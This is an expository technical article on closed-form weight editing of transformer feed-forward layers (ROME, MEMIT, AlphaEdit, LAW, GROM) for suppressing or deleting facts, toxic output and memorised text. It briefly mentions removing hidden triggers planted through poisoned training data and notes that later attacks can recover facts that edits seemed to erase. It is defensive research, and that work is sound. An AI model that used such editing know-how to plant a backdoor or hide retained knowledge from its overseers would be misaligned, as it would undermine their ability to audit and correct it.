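# Closed-form constrained weight editing for removing specific behaviours from transformer language models

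## How a feed-forward layer can be edited by solving an equation

A large language model predicts text one piece at a time, based on its weights, which are billions of numbers learned during training and arranged in matrices. The people who run a model sometimes want to remove one particular behaviour, such as reciting a copyrighted novel, revealing a private fact, producing abusive text after certain prompts, or reacting to a hidden trigger that somebody planted in the training data. They usually try to do this by training the model further.

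In closed-form weight editing, an engineer records the vectors that enter one weight matrix on the relevant inputs, decides which vectors should come out instead, and computes the new matrix from a formula, much as one fits a straight line to points by least squares. The calculation includes constraints that protect the rest of the model's behaviour, and methods differ mostly in those constraints. They all rely on the same few facts about how a transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, builds its output.

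### How a transformer adds up its prediction

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. In GPT-2 medium, the small model that Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, took apart, $d$ is 1,024. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 24 in this case. No layer overwrites it. Each one computes something from the vector and adds the result, so at any depth the vector is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step for layer $l$ as

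$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one token position. The term $a$ comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from earlier positions, and $m$ comes from the feed-forward layer (or MLP), which processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the output head multiplies $h$ to give one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

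The feed-forward layer itself has two matrices with a nonlinearity $\sigma$ between them. The up-projection expands the vector, typically to four times its length. The nonlinearity then acts on each entry; the simplest common choice, ReLU, sets negative entries to zero. The down-projection brings the result back to length $d$. Leaving out biases and normalisation:

$$x = \sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,h), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,x = \sum_i x_i v_i$$

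Each entry $x_i$ is the activation of one neuron, and $v_i$, the neuron's output vector, is the corresponding column of the down-projection. The layer's output is therefore a sum of fixed vectors, with weights that depend on the input. Many newer models use a gated version of the layer, but Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* that the same sum still holds, with the gate included in $x_i$, which can then be negative.

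### Feed-forward layers as memories

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that these layers work as a lookup. Each neuron's row in the up-projection is a "key" that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector is the "value" that the layer adds when the pattern occurs. To test this, they sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text openings that activated each neuron most, and asked graduate students to look for what the openings had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. For example, one neuron in the bottom layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the top layer responded to text about television shows.

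The evidence about the values is weaker. In about 3.5% of cases in the upper layers, the token that a neuron's output vector favoured most matched the actual next word of the example that activated the neuron most strongly. That is rare, but far above chance (0.0004%). It is also misleading to picture one fact per neuron, because a typical input activates hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it.

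Two years later, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) showed how each term in the sum above affects token scores, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. If $e_w$ is the output head's row for token $w$, then the term $x_i v_i$ adds $e_w \cdot x_i v_i$ to that token's score, ignoring normalisation. The product $e_w \cdot v_i$ is fixed in the weights, and only $x_i$ changes with the input. By raising $x_i for ten such terms in GPT-2, they cut the toxicity of its text by almost half. Researchers still study the memory reading. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it, as its title indicates, with a more recent tool, separate networks trained to split activations into readable features.

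Meng and colleagues redefined the key as the whole activation vector $x$ that enters the down-projection, and the value as the whole output vector $W_{\text{down}}\,x$. Under these definitions, the matrix is a linear associative memory, which stores many input-output pairs at once. The algebra of editing needs only these definitions, and it works for any matrix, whether or not the neurons mean anything to a human reader. Interpreting the layer as a memory gives a reason to expect that a change there will affect the right behaviour.

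### Why the down-projection is the usual target

Suppose an engineer adds a matrix $P$ to the down-projection $W$. For any key $x$, the new output is

$$(W + P)\,x = Wx + Px$$

The output changes by exactly $Px$, and because it is added directly to the residual stream, the residual stream at that layer changes by the same amount. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, a method for removing whole bodies of text, name two other matrices with this property: the last matrix of the attention block, and the output head, whose output is the logits. They choose the down-projection because of the work on stored facts.

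The layer's output is not linear in the up-projection's weights, because a nonlinearity follows the up-projection. If a ReLU neuron's input is −3, adding 2 leaves its output at zero, but adding 4 raises it to 1. An edit's effect therefore depends on each neuron's pre-activation value on each input, which no single linear equation covers. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, describe how WARP, an earlier repair method for classifiers, replaces the nonlinear effect with a linear approximation, solves, and then has to estimate again. Their own method avoids this by editing the output head, where the difference between two tokens' logits is exactly linear in the weights.

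For a middle layer, though, the solution is exact only at that layer, and an edit that solves the equation perfectly can still fail. The attention, feed-forward and normalisation steps that follow are not linear, so Hakimi and colleagues measure the side effects of their edits empirically instead of trying to derive them. *DOW-KE* (2026) raises a related problem for methods that spread an edit over several layers. Each layer's formula fits only the local target assigned to that layer and does not directly enforce the final target.

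### The problem to solve

The engineer starts with a forget set, which shows the behaviour to remove, and a retain set, which shows behaviour to keep. Running the unedited model on both and recording the input to $W$ at each relevant token position gives two collections of keys. As columns of matrices these are $X_f$ (forget keys) and $X_r$ (retain keys). A further matrix $D$ holds the desired change in output for each forget key. The edit should then satisfy, as nearly as possible,

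$$P X_f = D, \qquad P X_r = 0, \qquad \|P\| \text{ small}$$

There are different ways to choose $D$. To make a token less likely, *GROM* points the change opposite to the output head's row for that token, since that row is the direction in the residual stream that most directly raises the token's logit. Meng and colleagues want the model to give a particular new answer, so they first use gradient descent to find an output vector that produces it, and then compute the weight change by formula. "Closed-form" therefore describes the weight change, but not always the whole procedure.

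The requirements conflict because keys overlap. If a forget key is a weighted sum of retain keys, and $P$ sends every retain key to zero, then $P$ also sends the forget key to zero and the edit does nothing. This is not rare, because a key in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 entries, so any 4,096 linearly independent retain keys span the whole space, and every possible forget key is a weighted sum of them. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *AlphaEdit*, a method for updating facts, that the common practice is to estimate the retained keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Protecting all of those keys exactly may leave no room to edit, so in practice one of the requirements has to be relaxed.

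With few keys, infinitely many matrices $P$ meet the first two conditions, and the size requirement narrows them to one. Keeping $P$ small also limits the damage on inputs in neither set, since the shift $Px$ can be no larger than the size of $P$ times the length of $x$.

### Forms a constraint can take

The strictest way to treat the forget side is as a hard constraint, which the edit must satisfy exactly. Meng and colleagues require the edited matrix $\hat W$ to return a chosen value $v_*$ for a chosen key $x_*$, so that $\hat W x_* = v_*$, and minimise the squared error on the other keys subject to that constraint. The constraint is easy to meet for a single fact, but with many overlapping keys an exact solution may need a very large $P$ or may not exist.

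A penalty is the soft alternative. *GROM* adds up the squared misses on both sets and the squared size of the edit, each with its own weight, and minimises the total:

$$\min_P \; \lambda_r \|P X_r\|^2 + \lambda_f \|P X_f - D\|^2 + \mu \|P\|^2$$

The last term is a ridge penalty, which guarantees a unique solution. That solution satisfies the conditions only approximately. The engineer chooses the weights in the objective to balance removing the target behaviour against damaging others.

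Fang and colleagues objected that such trade-offs gave earlier editors too little control over retained knowledge, and imposed a null-space constraint instead. They build a projection matrix $\Pi$ that removes from any key its components along the directions the retained keys use, and apply $P\Pi$ in place of $P$. This makes $P\Pi X_r = 0$ for any $P$, so the optimisation can focus on the new facts. In practice, the retained keys use nearly every direction a little, so the method counts a direction as free when its eigenvalue, a measure of how heavily the retained keys use it, is at most $10^{-2}$. With this threshold, $P\Pi X_r$ is only approximately zero.

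Projection can also act on the output side of the matrix. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) find directions in the residual stream that are associated with toxic language and replace $W$ by $(I - \Pi)W$, where $\Pi$ now projects onto those directions. The edited matrix cannot add anything along them, whatever the input. The formula contains no retain keys, so any protection for other behaviour comes from the choice of directions. Before choosing them, Uppaal and colleagues remove the average direction of ordinary text, which mostly encodes frequent words.

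An edit does not always need an exact target. Hsu and colleagues require only that an acceptable token $j$ score higher than a toxic token $t$ by some margin. At the output head, this condition is $(w_j - w_t) \cdot h \ge \text{margin}$, where $w_j$ and $w_t$ are the two tokens' rows. Many solutions satisfy this inequality, and no single formula gives the smallest. Finding it requires a numerical solver for a quadratic programme, which is a problem with a squared objective and linear conditions. This method is not strictly closed-form, but it belongs with the other cases because the conditions on the weights are still explicit and linear.

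### Compared with fine-tuning and steering

Fine-tuning reaches new weights by many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the model's error on a set of examples. LoRA, a cheaper variant, limits the change to the product of two thin matrices. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the model's internal state while it runs. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write all of them as one expression,

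$$(W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,x + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

where $b$ is a constant vector called the bias, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength. Fine-tuning changes $W$ and $b$, LoRA changes $W$ only, and steering amounts to changing $b$ only. A closed-form edit changes $W$, like fine-tuning, by a different route.

A fixed steering vector is the same for every input, whereas $Px$ depends on the key and can be large on forget keys and zero on retain keys. A matrix can therefore be constrained to leave chosen inputs unchanged, which is not possible with a constant vector. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) establishes an equivalence between the two kinds of change, but only locally and to first order, and the equivalence may not hold when the changes are large.

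Steering is easier to undo than a closed-form edit. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, count reversibility among steering's main advantages over fine-tuning. Anyone who has kept $P$ can also undo a closed-form edit by subtracting it, but the attraction of such an edit is that the change sits in the weights, so the model needs no extra machinery when it runs.

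It is less clear whether closed-form editing is better than fine-tuning. The formula gives the best answer to the problem as stated, without a learning rate or a stopping rule, and Hsu and colleagues report that their repairs stayed stable with a handful of examples, where fine-tuning often oscillated or failed to converge. But most of these edits optimise one layer's output, while fine-tuning optimises the text the model produces. Changing the method also does not prevent interventions from damaging that text. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned weights, LoRA and steering all made text less coherent as their strength increased, along similar curves.

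### Suppressing, redirecting and deleting

Papers on this subject use "unlearning", "erasing" and "forgetting" for quite different achievements. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the field should separate them. Suppression makes an output less likely. Redirection, which they file under knowledge editing, puts another answer in its place. Deletion removes the influence that certain training data had on the model, and for this they want a precise standard. Let $\Theta'$ be the edited model and $\Theta_R$ a model that someone trains from scratch on everything except the forget set. Training involves chance, so each has a distribution $\mathcal{L}$ over possible outcomes, and deletion means that the two distributions lie within a tolerance $\tau$:

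$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

A model that never saw a text can still guess some answers about it, so a modest score on the forget set may be closer to deletion than a score of zero, which a model can get by refusing every question. If a company trained a model on stolen mathematical solutions, making it fail those problems would be weak evidence of deletion if it kept the general skill it gained from them.

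Much of this is arguably a matter of terminology. Someone who wants a model to stop producing abuse has no list of training documents to delete and may not care about the standard. Yoon and colleagues would agree, but would call the result suppression. By that test, most closed-form edits suppress or redirect. Hakimi and colleagues say they do not claim to remove the underlying information. Batorski and colleagues claim that *GROM* removes content from the weights rather than masking it, yet its target for generated text is a push against particular tokens. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a push deletes anything, since this cannot be determined from the formula alone.

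Lee and colleagues found a clear case of suppression without deletion, though in a model they had trained rather than edited by formula. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected continuations, to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. Its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the output vectors that promote toxic words barely changed. The model only activated them less strongly, and Lee and colleagues could switch them back on.

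The location of an edit limits what it could delete. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that suppression depends on the decoder, the part that turns hidden states into words, while erasure from the hidden states depends on the rest of the network. An edit to the output head does not change the hidden states for a given text, because the head comes after all of them. An edit to a middle layer changes the hidden states in later layers, so it could delete information from them, but this is not guaranteed. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) uses "true forgetting" only for removal that withstands an attacker with full access to the weights, and calls it an open challenge for large models.

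Deleting more also has a drawback, which Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) worked out in *Hidden not Deleted* using a network small enough to trace by hand. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers, so features have to share directions. After they trained it to stop reporting one feature, B, detection of B dropped to chance (0.505 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing). Restoring a single bias raised it to 0.815. Restoring the bias did not work when training could also change the internal representation, so a network that stops reporting a feature may have either hidden or deleted it.

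They also tried projecting out B's direction. This leaves a fraction $1 - \rho^2$ of the squared length of another feature, A, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' directions. When the directions were exactly opposite, the projection removed all of A's contribution, and the error in reconstructing A rose from 0.020 to 0.046. Suppressing B at the output had not changed A's error.

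## Erasing stored facts, one or many at a time

Researchers worked out most of the algebra of closed-form editing on single facts, such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle". Each fact has a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of) and an object (Seattle). Meng and colleagues published ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in 2022. It changes the object by imposing a hard constraint on one key. They designed it to replace facts, and researchers have since adapted it to delete them.

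### The ROME formula

The first step is to find the right key. Meng and colleagues took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) predicted correctly and scrambled the subject's name with random noise. The average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored one internal vector at a time. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the name, around layer 15, raised the probability to 15.0%, and the feed-forward layers accounted for most of the effect at that token. ROME's key $k$ is therefore the input to a middle layer's down-projection at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over several random openings placed before the name.

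Let $W$ be the down-projection, $v$ the output the engineer wants for $k$, and $K$ a matrix whose columns are ordinary keys. The edit $P$ should produce $v$ while changing the outputs for ordinary keys as little as possible:

$$\min_P \tfrac12\|PK\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (W+P)\,k = v$$

The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrange multiplier, here an unknown vector $\Lambda$ attached to the constraint:

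$$L = \tfrac12\|PK\|^2 - \Lambda^T\big(Pk - (v - Wk)\big)$$

At the solution, the derivative of $L$ with respect to $P$ is zero, which gives $P\,KK^T = \Lambda k^T$. With $C = KK^T$, and assuming that $C$ has an inverse, $P = \Lambda (C^{-1}k)^T$. Putting this into the constraint gives $\Lambda = (v - Wk)/(k^T C^{-1} k)$, so the edited matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

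The change is called "rank-one" because it is one column times one row. It shifts the output for every input along the same direction, $v - Wk$, by an amount that depends on the input.

Meng and colleagues assume that $W$ is already the best least-squares fit to a set of stored keys and values. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still lists this assumption for ROME's successor. Ordinary training does not guarantee such a fit, but the version above doesn't need one because it is defined only in terms of changes in output.

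### What the second-moment matrix does

$C$ is the second-moment matrix of the ordinary keys. It is large in directions that those keys use often or strongly. To see its effect, take any other key $q$ and ask what fraction of the intended change also lands on it:

$$\text{leak}(q) = \frac{k^T C^{-1} q}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

Suppose $k = (1, 0)$ and $q = (0.6, 0.8)$. If ordinary text uses both directions equally, so that $C = I$, the leak is the dot product of the two keys, 0.6. An edit meant for $k$ then shifts the output for $q$ by 60% as much as it shifts the output for $k$.

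Suppose that ordinary text also contains nine copies of $q$, so that $C = I + 9qq^T$. Then $C^{-1} = I - 0.9\,qq^T$, which gives $C^{-1}k = (0.676, -0.432)$ and a leak of $0.06/0.676$, or about 9%. The overlap between $k$ and $q$ is the same as before, but the row that the edit multiplies each key by has changed from $(1, 0)$ to about $(1, -0.64)$. The new row still gives exactly 1 on $k$, so the constraint holds, and its second entry cancels most of the response to $q$. With 99 copies of $q$ the leak drops below 1%. Null-space methods aim for a leak of zero, which this edit never reaches, however many copies there are.

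This protection also makes the new row 19% longer, and a third key, $(0.6, -0.8)$, now receives 111% of the intended change instead of 60%. $C$ moves the side effects from common keys to rare ones. That is usually sensible in a language model, though a test on common text could easily miss the damage to rare keys.

Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text, using every kind of token, not just names.

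### Finding the value

Meng and colleagues find $v$ by gradient descent, taking at most 20 steps per fact. They put a trial vector in place of the layer's output and adjust it until the model gives the new object. A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" close to the original ones. This second term matters because the key identifies only the subject. The model uses the layer's output for "Space Needle" in answering every question about the Space Needle, so a $v$ chosen only to produce the new object could also change what kind of thing the model treats it as.

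ROME works well for single edits. It was tested on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset built for the purpose. The edited model gave the new object a higher probability than the true one in 100.0% of cases on the original wording and in 96.4% on rephrasings. For related subjects that should not have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, against 78.1% before editing. Plain fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the original wording, but only 40.4% on the related subjects. However, 15 volunteers found text from the ROME-edited model somewhat less fluent than text from a more constrained form of fine-tuning.

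The choice of key and value may matter as much as the formula. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Knowledge Editing with Subspace-Aware Key-Value Mappings*, kept the formula of AlphaEdit, a later editor, and changed only the key and value. They removed from the key what most names have in common, and confined the change in the residual stream to two directions, one that raises the new object's logit and another that lowers the old object's. On Llama-3-8B, the share of related facts that survived rose from 31.0% to 74.2%, and 99.7% of the edits still worked.

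### Thousands of facts at once

Thousands of hard constraints would probably conflict or badly damage the model, which is the reason that *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) gives for relaxing them. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, did so with a method called MEMIT. Let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys of the facts to change, and those of $R = V_1 - WK_1$ the changes wanted in their outputs. MEMIT minimises

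$$\|PK_0\|^2 + \|PK_1 - R\|^2$$

where $K_0$ holds the ordinary keys. Setting the derivative to zero gives $P(K_0K_0^T + K_1K_1^T) = RK_1^T$, and therefore

$$P = R K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T]$$

The stored keys enter only through $C_0$, which is estimated from a sample of text, so there is no need to know each key individually. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the old associations count relative to the new ones, and is typically about 15,000.

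*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, with a hard constraint in ROME and a penalty in MEMIT. For a single fact, the MEMIT edit is the ROME edit multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, where $s = k^T C_0^{-1} k$. In the example with nine copies of $q$, $s$ is 0.676, so $k$ receives 40% of the intended change and $q$ receives 3.6%, which is still 9% of the change to $k$. With one fact, the penalty therefore protects other keys only by shrinking the whole edit. It becomes useful with many facts, where it can settle conflicts between them. MEMIT also makes up for weak individual edits by spreading the change over several layers.

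MEMIT handles large numbers of edits much better than ROME. After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the true one in 98.9% of cases on the original wording and 88.6% on rephrasings. For related subjects, the true answer was more probable in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before editing. ROME, applied one fact at a time, scored about 50% on all three measures, the same as guessing between two answers, and had started to degrade at 32 edits. With only a few edits, however, ROME carried over better to rephrasings, which Meng and colleagues attribute to its hard constraint.

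### A target when nothing replaces the fact

The formulas accept any value, so one way to delete a fact is to replace its answer with something empty, often the special token that marks the end of a text. For example, an engineer can run the usual gradient search for a vector that makes the model stop after "The mother tongue of David is", then insert that vector with MEMIT.

An edit can also replace a fact with a refusal. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove 40 facts from Llama-2-7B by making "I don't know" the new object. They measured how much of the correct answer still appeared in the model's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. ROME scored 0.01 on the facts to forget and MEMIT 0.02, but both also wiped out nearly all the facts to keep, scoring 0.04 and 0.01 on those. AlphaEdit did much better, with 0.08 on the facts to forget and 0.69 on those to keep.

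Oddly, MEMIT handled 10,000 replacements in one model but failed at 40 refusals in another. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to long sequences of edits, and found that both older methods worked well once they merged several questions into one, with a single refusal as the target. The model may also contribute. In *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) got at most about 75% of MEMIT edits to take hold in Llama-2-7B, compared with over 96% in the older GPT models, and suspected that their settings were the cause.

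Both targets give the model something new to output, without requiring that the old output disappear from the vector. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, add that requirement. Their target is also the end-of-text state, but the layer's new output for a forgotten fact must be orthogonal to its old output. If the columns of $M_f$ are the old outputs and those of $K_f$ the keys, the condition is

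$$M_f^T\, W' K_f = 0$$

Lin and colleagues meet this constraint exactly, and still get a closed-form solution, by multiplying $W$ from the left by a matrix that deletes the old output directions. The deletion applies to every input, not just to the forgotten subjects. It also removes more than the targeted fact, because the old output contains everything the layer adds about a subject. With $n$ facts the layer loses up to $n$ of its output directions, so they recommend the formula only for small forget sets and use gradient descent for larger ones.

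### Deleting without a target

Wang and colleagues objected to using an empty replacement because a model has finite capacity, and teaching it 300,000 new associations with the end-of-text token may have side effects. They preferred to remove the old associations.

On paper, this is easy. Suppose that $W$ really is the least-squares fit to stored keys $K$ and values $V$, so that $WC = VK^T$. The facts to erase, with keys $K_w$ and values $V_w$, are among those pairs. Forgetting them means fitting the matrix again without them:

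$$(W + P)(C - K_wK_w^T) = WC - V_wK_w^T$$

which rearranges to

$$P = -(V_w - WK_w)\,K_w^T\,(C - K_wK_w^T)^{-1}$$

This is MEMIT's formula with some signs reversed. It is hard to apply because it requires $V_w$, the values that training was in effect optimizing the matrix to store, which can differ from what the matrix now returns. Wang and colleagues point out that these values exist in theory but are impractical to find. Replacing $V_w$ with the matrix's own output, $WK_w$, makes the bracketed term zero, so the edit does nothing.

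Their method, LAW (for Large Scale Washing), gives up on the formula. It looks for the edit that disturbs the erased keys most, within a limit $\beta$ on how much it disturbs ordinary ones:

$$\max_P \|PK_w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|PK\|^2}{\|K\|^2} \le \beta$$

The objective rewards a large disturbance in any direction. Maximising it exactly would use the whole allowance on the one input direction in which the erased keys stand out most from ordinary text, which could scramble some facts thoroughly and barely touch others. Wang and colleagues instead used an iterative optimiser and found that the result depends heavily on where it starts. With $\beta = 0.2$, GPT-2 XL still recalled 88% of the facts it had known in zsRE, a question-answering dataset, when the optimiser started from a random point, but only 0.08% when it started from a MEMIT edit to the end-of-text token. LAW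 is therefore best understood as a MEMIT edit taken further by iterative optimisation, so the full procedure is not closed-form.

The largest test used 332,036 facts from Wikipedia, of which GPT-2 XL knew 26,896. The model still produced the right answer within ten tokens for 29.7% of those known facts after MEMIT and 19.3% after LAW. LAW removed more facts but also lowered average accuracy on three language and reasoning tests further, from 51.1% to 48.3%, compared with 50.3% after MEMIT. Fine-tuning towards the end-of-text token reduced the share of correct answers to 4.5% but severely damaged the model, whose reasoning average fell to 33.1%.

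About a fifth of the facts survive, which is a poor result for anyone with a legal duty to delete them. It is also unclear what the model should output instead. When asked for a citizenship that should have been Norway, the washed model answered Denmark. Wang and colleagues accept that the model may make things up, and suggest that later training could teach it to answer "I don't know". The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* classes model editing as behavioural suppression of the targeted facts. Later attacks can recover some facts that edits seemed to erase.

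### Edits that work in one direction

A simpler way around these edits, which needs no attack, is to leave the subject's name out of the prompt. ROME's edit shifts an output in proportion to the dot product of the input with $C^{-1}k$, where $k$ is the key computed from the subject's name. A prompt without the name normally produces no similar key, so the model behaves as it did before. Suppose an engineer erases the fact that Tim Cook is the chief executive of Apple, using the key for "Tim Cook". The prompt "The CEO of Apple is" produces the key for "Apple" instead, and the model can still complete it with "Tim Cook".

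Meng and colleagues noted that both methods need a separate edit for each direction of a fact. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) introduced a benchmark for this problem and found that most existing editing methods did badly on questions that gave the object and asked for the subject.

Unedited models also do worse on reversed questions, but they can still answer many of them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 74% of facts from reversed questions, against 82.9% from direct ones. In a multiple-choice test, reversed questions were no harder for models than direct ones. Models usually store the reverse association, and an edit keyed to the subject leaves it in place.

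Diffusion language models can have the same problem, even though they fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right, and so can learn both directions from the same sentence. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that an update fitted to one key can fail to activate when the question starts from the other end of the statement. It proposes building keys from both ends and editing both. MEMIT can also do this by taking the two directions as separate entries in one batch, but the engineer has to list every name through which the model might reach the fact.

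## Unlearning a body of text by ridge regression, and what it costs

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit need a list of facts, each with a subject whose name supplies the key. Nobody has such a list for a novel or for several years of news articles. GROM (Gradient-free Rapid One-shot Machine-unlearning), which Batorski and colleagues published in August 2026, takes its keys from the running text instead, so it can work on a whole book. It also skips the gradient search that ROME and MEMIT use to find target values, because the engineer specifies the target directly.

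### Collecting keys and solving for the edit

The engineer runs the unedited model over the forget text and records the input to the chosen matrix at every position whose next token the model should stop predicting. These are the positions that predict the answer's tokens if the text is a question with an answer, or all positions if it is a book. The engineer also runs the model over the retain text to get the retain keys. A long text yields more keys than the calculation needs, so GROM keeps only a fixed number.

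Let the columns of $X_f$ be the $s$ forget keys and those of $X_r$ the $r$ retain keys. Column $d_j$ of $D$ is the change the engineer wants in the output for forget key $j$. GROM minimises

$$L(P) = \frac{w_r}{r}\|PX_r\|^2 + \frac{w_f}{s}\|PX_f - D\|^2 + \mu\|P\|^2$$

Dividing by $r$ and $s$ turns the first two terms into averages, so a long retain text does not outweigh a short forget text merely by supplying more keys. To solve the problem, write each squared size as a trace, $\|M\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(MM^T)$, where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Collecting terms gives

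$$L(P) = \mathrm{tr}(PAP^T) - \frac{2w_f}{s}\,\mathrm{tr}(PX_fD^T) + \text{constant}$$

$$A = \frac{w_r}{r}X_rX_r^T + \frac{w_f}{s}X_fX_f^T + \mu I$$

The gradient with respect to $P$ is $2PA - \frac{2w_f}{s}DX_f^T$. Setting it to zero and multiplying by $A^{-1}$ from the right gives the edit:

$$P^\star = \frac{w_f}{s}\,D X_f^T A^{-1}$$

The inverse of $A$ always exists. For any nonzero vector $v$, the first two terms of $A$ contribute nonnegative squares to $v^TAv$, and the ridge term contributes $\mu\|v\|^2$, which is positive. For the same reason, $L$ curves upwards in every direction, so $P^\star$ is its only minimum.

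Apart from the ridge term and the weights, this is MEMIT's formula, with $D$ in place of the changes that MEMIT finds by gradient search. Its effect on a single input $x$ is easier to interpret:

$$P^\star x = \frac{w_f}{s}\sum_j d_j\,\big(x_j^T A^{-1} x\big)$$

The edit sums the targets of all the forget positions, weighting each by the similarity between $x$ and the key $x_j$ recorded there. Directions in which the retain keys have large components contribute little to that similarity, because $A^{-1}$ shrinks them, as $C^{-1}$ does in ROME. If $x$ is similar to a key recorded where the next word in the book was "wand", the edit pushes the output away from "wand".

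The objective penalises changes to the model's behaviour on retained data but does not prevent them, so only measurements can show how much of that behaviour the edited model keeps. Batorski and colleagues nevertheless describe the update as "strictly preserving its behavior on retained data".

### Two kinds of target

For text that the model might generate, GROM uses token suppression. If $g_j$ is the token that followed position $j$ in the forget text, the target is

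$$d_j = -\beta\,\alpha_j\,u_j$$

where $u_j$ is the output head's row for $g_j$, scaled to length 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength. Moving the output against $u_j$ lowers that token's logit. When the engineer edits the output head itself, $u_j$ is simply a vector with a 1 in the entry for $g_j$ and zeros elsewhere.

The specificity weight $\alpha_j$ prevents the edit from suppressing ordinary words. It compares how often the token occurs in the two texts:

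$$\alpha_j = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{frequency of } g_j \text{ in the retain text}}{\text{frequency of } g_j \text{ in the forget text}}\right)$$

A name that makes up 0.5% of the forget text and 0.1% of the retain text gets a weight of 0.8. A word such as "the", about equally common in both, gets a weight near zero.

Batorski and colleagues tested the effect of the weight by setting it to 1 for every token. On a test with news articles, the overall score dropped from 55.5 to 42.1, barely above the unedited model's 40.5. On a test with novels, it dropped from 76.2 to 72.4. On two tests with invented authors, scores of 0.79 and 0.75 both dropped to 0.73. Much of GROM's advantage on news therefore comes from counting words, which any other method could also do.

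Token suppression has little effect on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, because the model answers with a letter rather than the words of the forget text. For this case GROM uses representation corruption. The engineer draws one random direction $u$ and sets $d_j = c\,u$ for every forget position, so that all inputs resembling the forget text get the same meaningless shift. The formula for $P^\star$ stays the same.

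Two settings, $\beta$ and the retain weight $w_r$, need care. On the larger test with invented authors, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 45 raised the forgetting score from 0.20 to 0.87, while a score for general usefulness stayed at 0.60. At $\beta = 200$, the usefulness score had fallen to 0.13. It fell to zero with no retain term ($w_r = 0$), and a very large retain term ($w_r = 1600$) reduced the forgetting score to 0.37. The ridge penalty mattered little over a wide range. The best settings do not carry over from one case to another: $\beta$ was 65 in one test with invented authors and 1,000 in the other, and $w_r$ ranged from 10 to 1,000 across the benchmarks. An engineer may therefore have to solve the formula many times to find settings that work, although each solution takes only one step.

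### Invented authors and single facts

TOFU is a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. Information about them appears only in this data, so researchers can compare the edited model with a reference model trained on everything except the forget set. TOFU-5% and TOFU-10% remove 5% and 10% of the authors. The forgetting score averages three measures, each subtracted from 1: how closely the model's answer matches the true one, the probability the model assigns to the true answer, and how much of the true answer the model reproduces when given its beginning. Utility combines nine scores on the remaining invented authors, real authors and facts about the world. The final score is the average of forgetting and utility.

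On TOFU-5%, with Llama-2-7B-Chat, GROM scored 0.79. The next best method, which fine-tunes the model to do worse on the forget set and well on the retain set, scored 0.77. ROME and ZeroUnlearn both scored 0.68, MEMIT scored 0.65 and AlphaEdit scored 0.52. ZeroUnlearn is Lin and colleagues' method, which makes the new output orthogonal to the old one. On TOFU-10%, with the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, GROM scored 0.75, the best fine-tuning method scored 0.73 and the four editors scored between 0.56 and 0.64.

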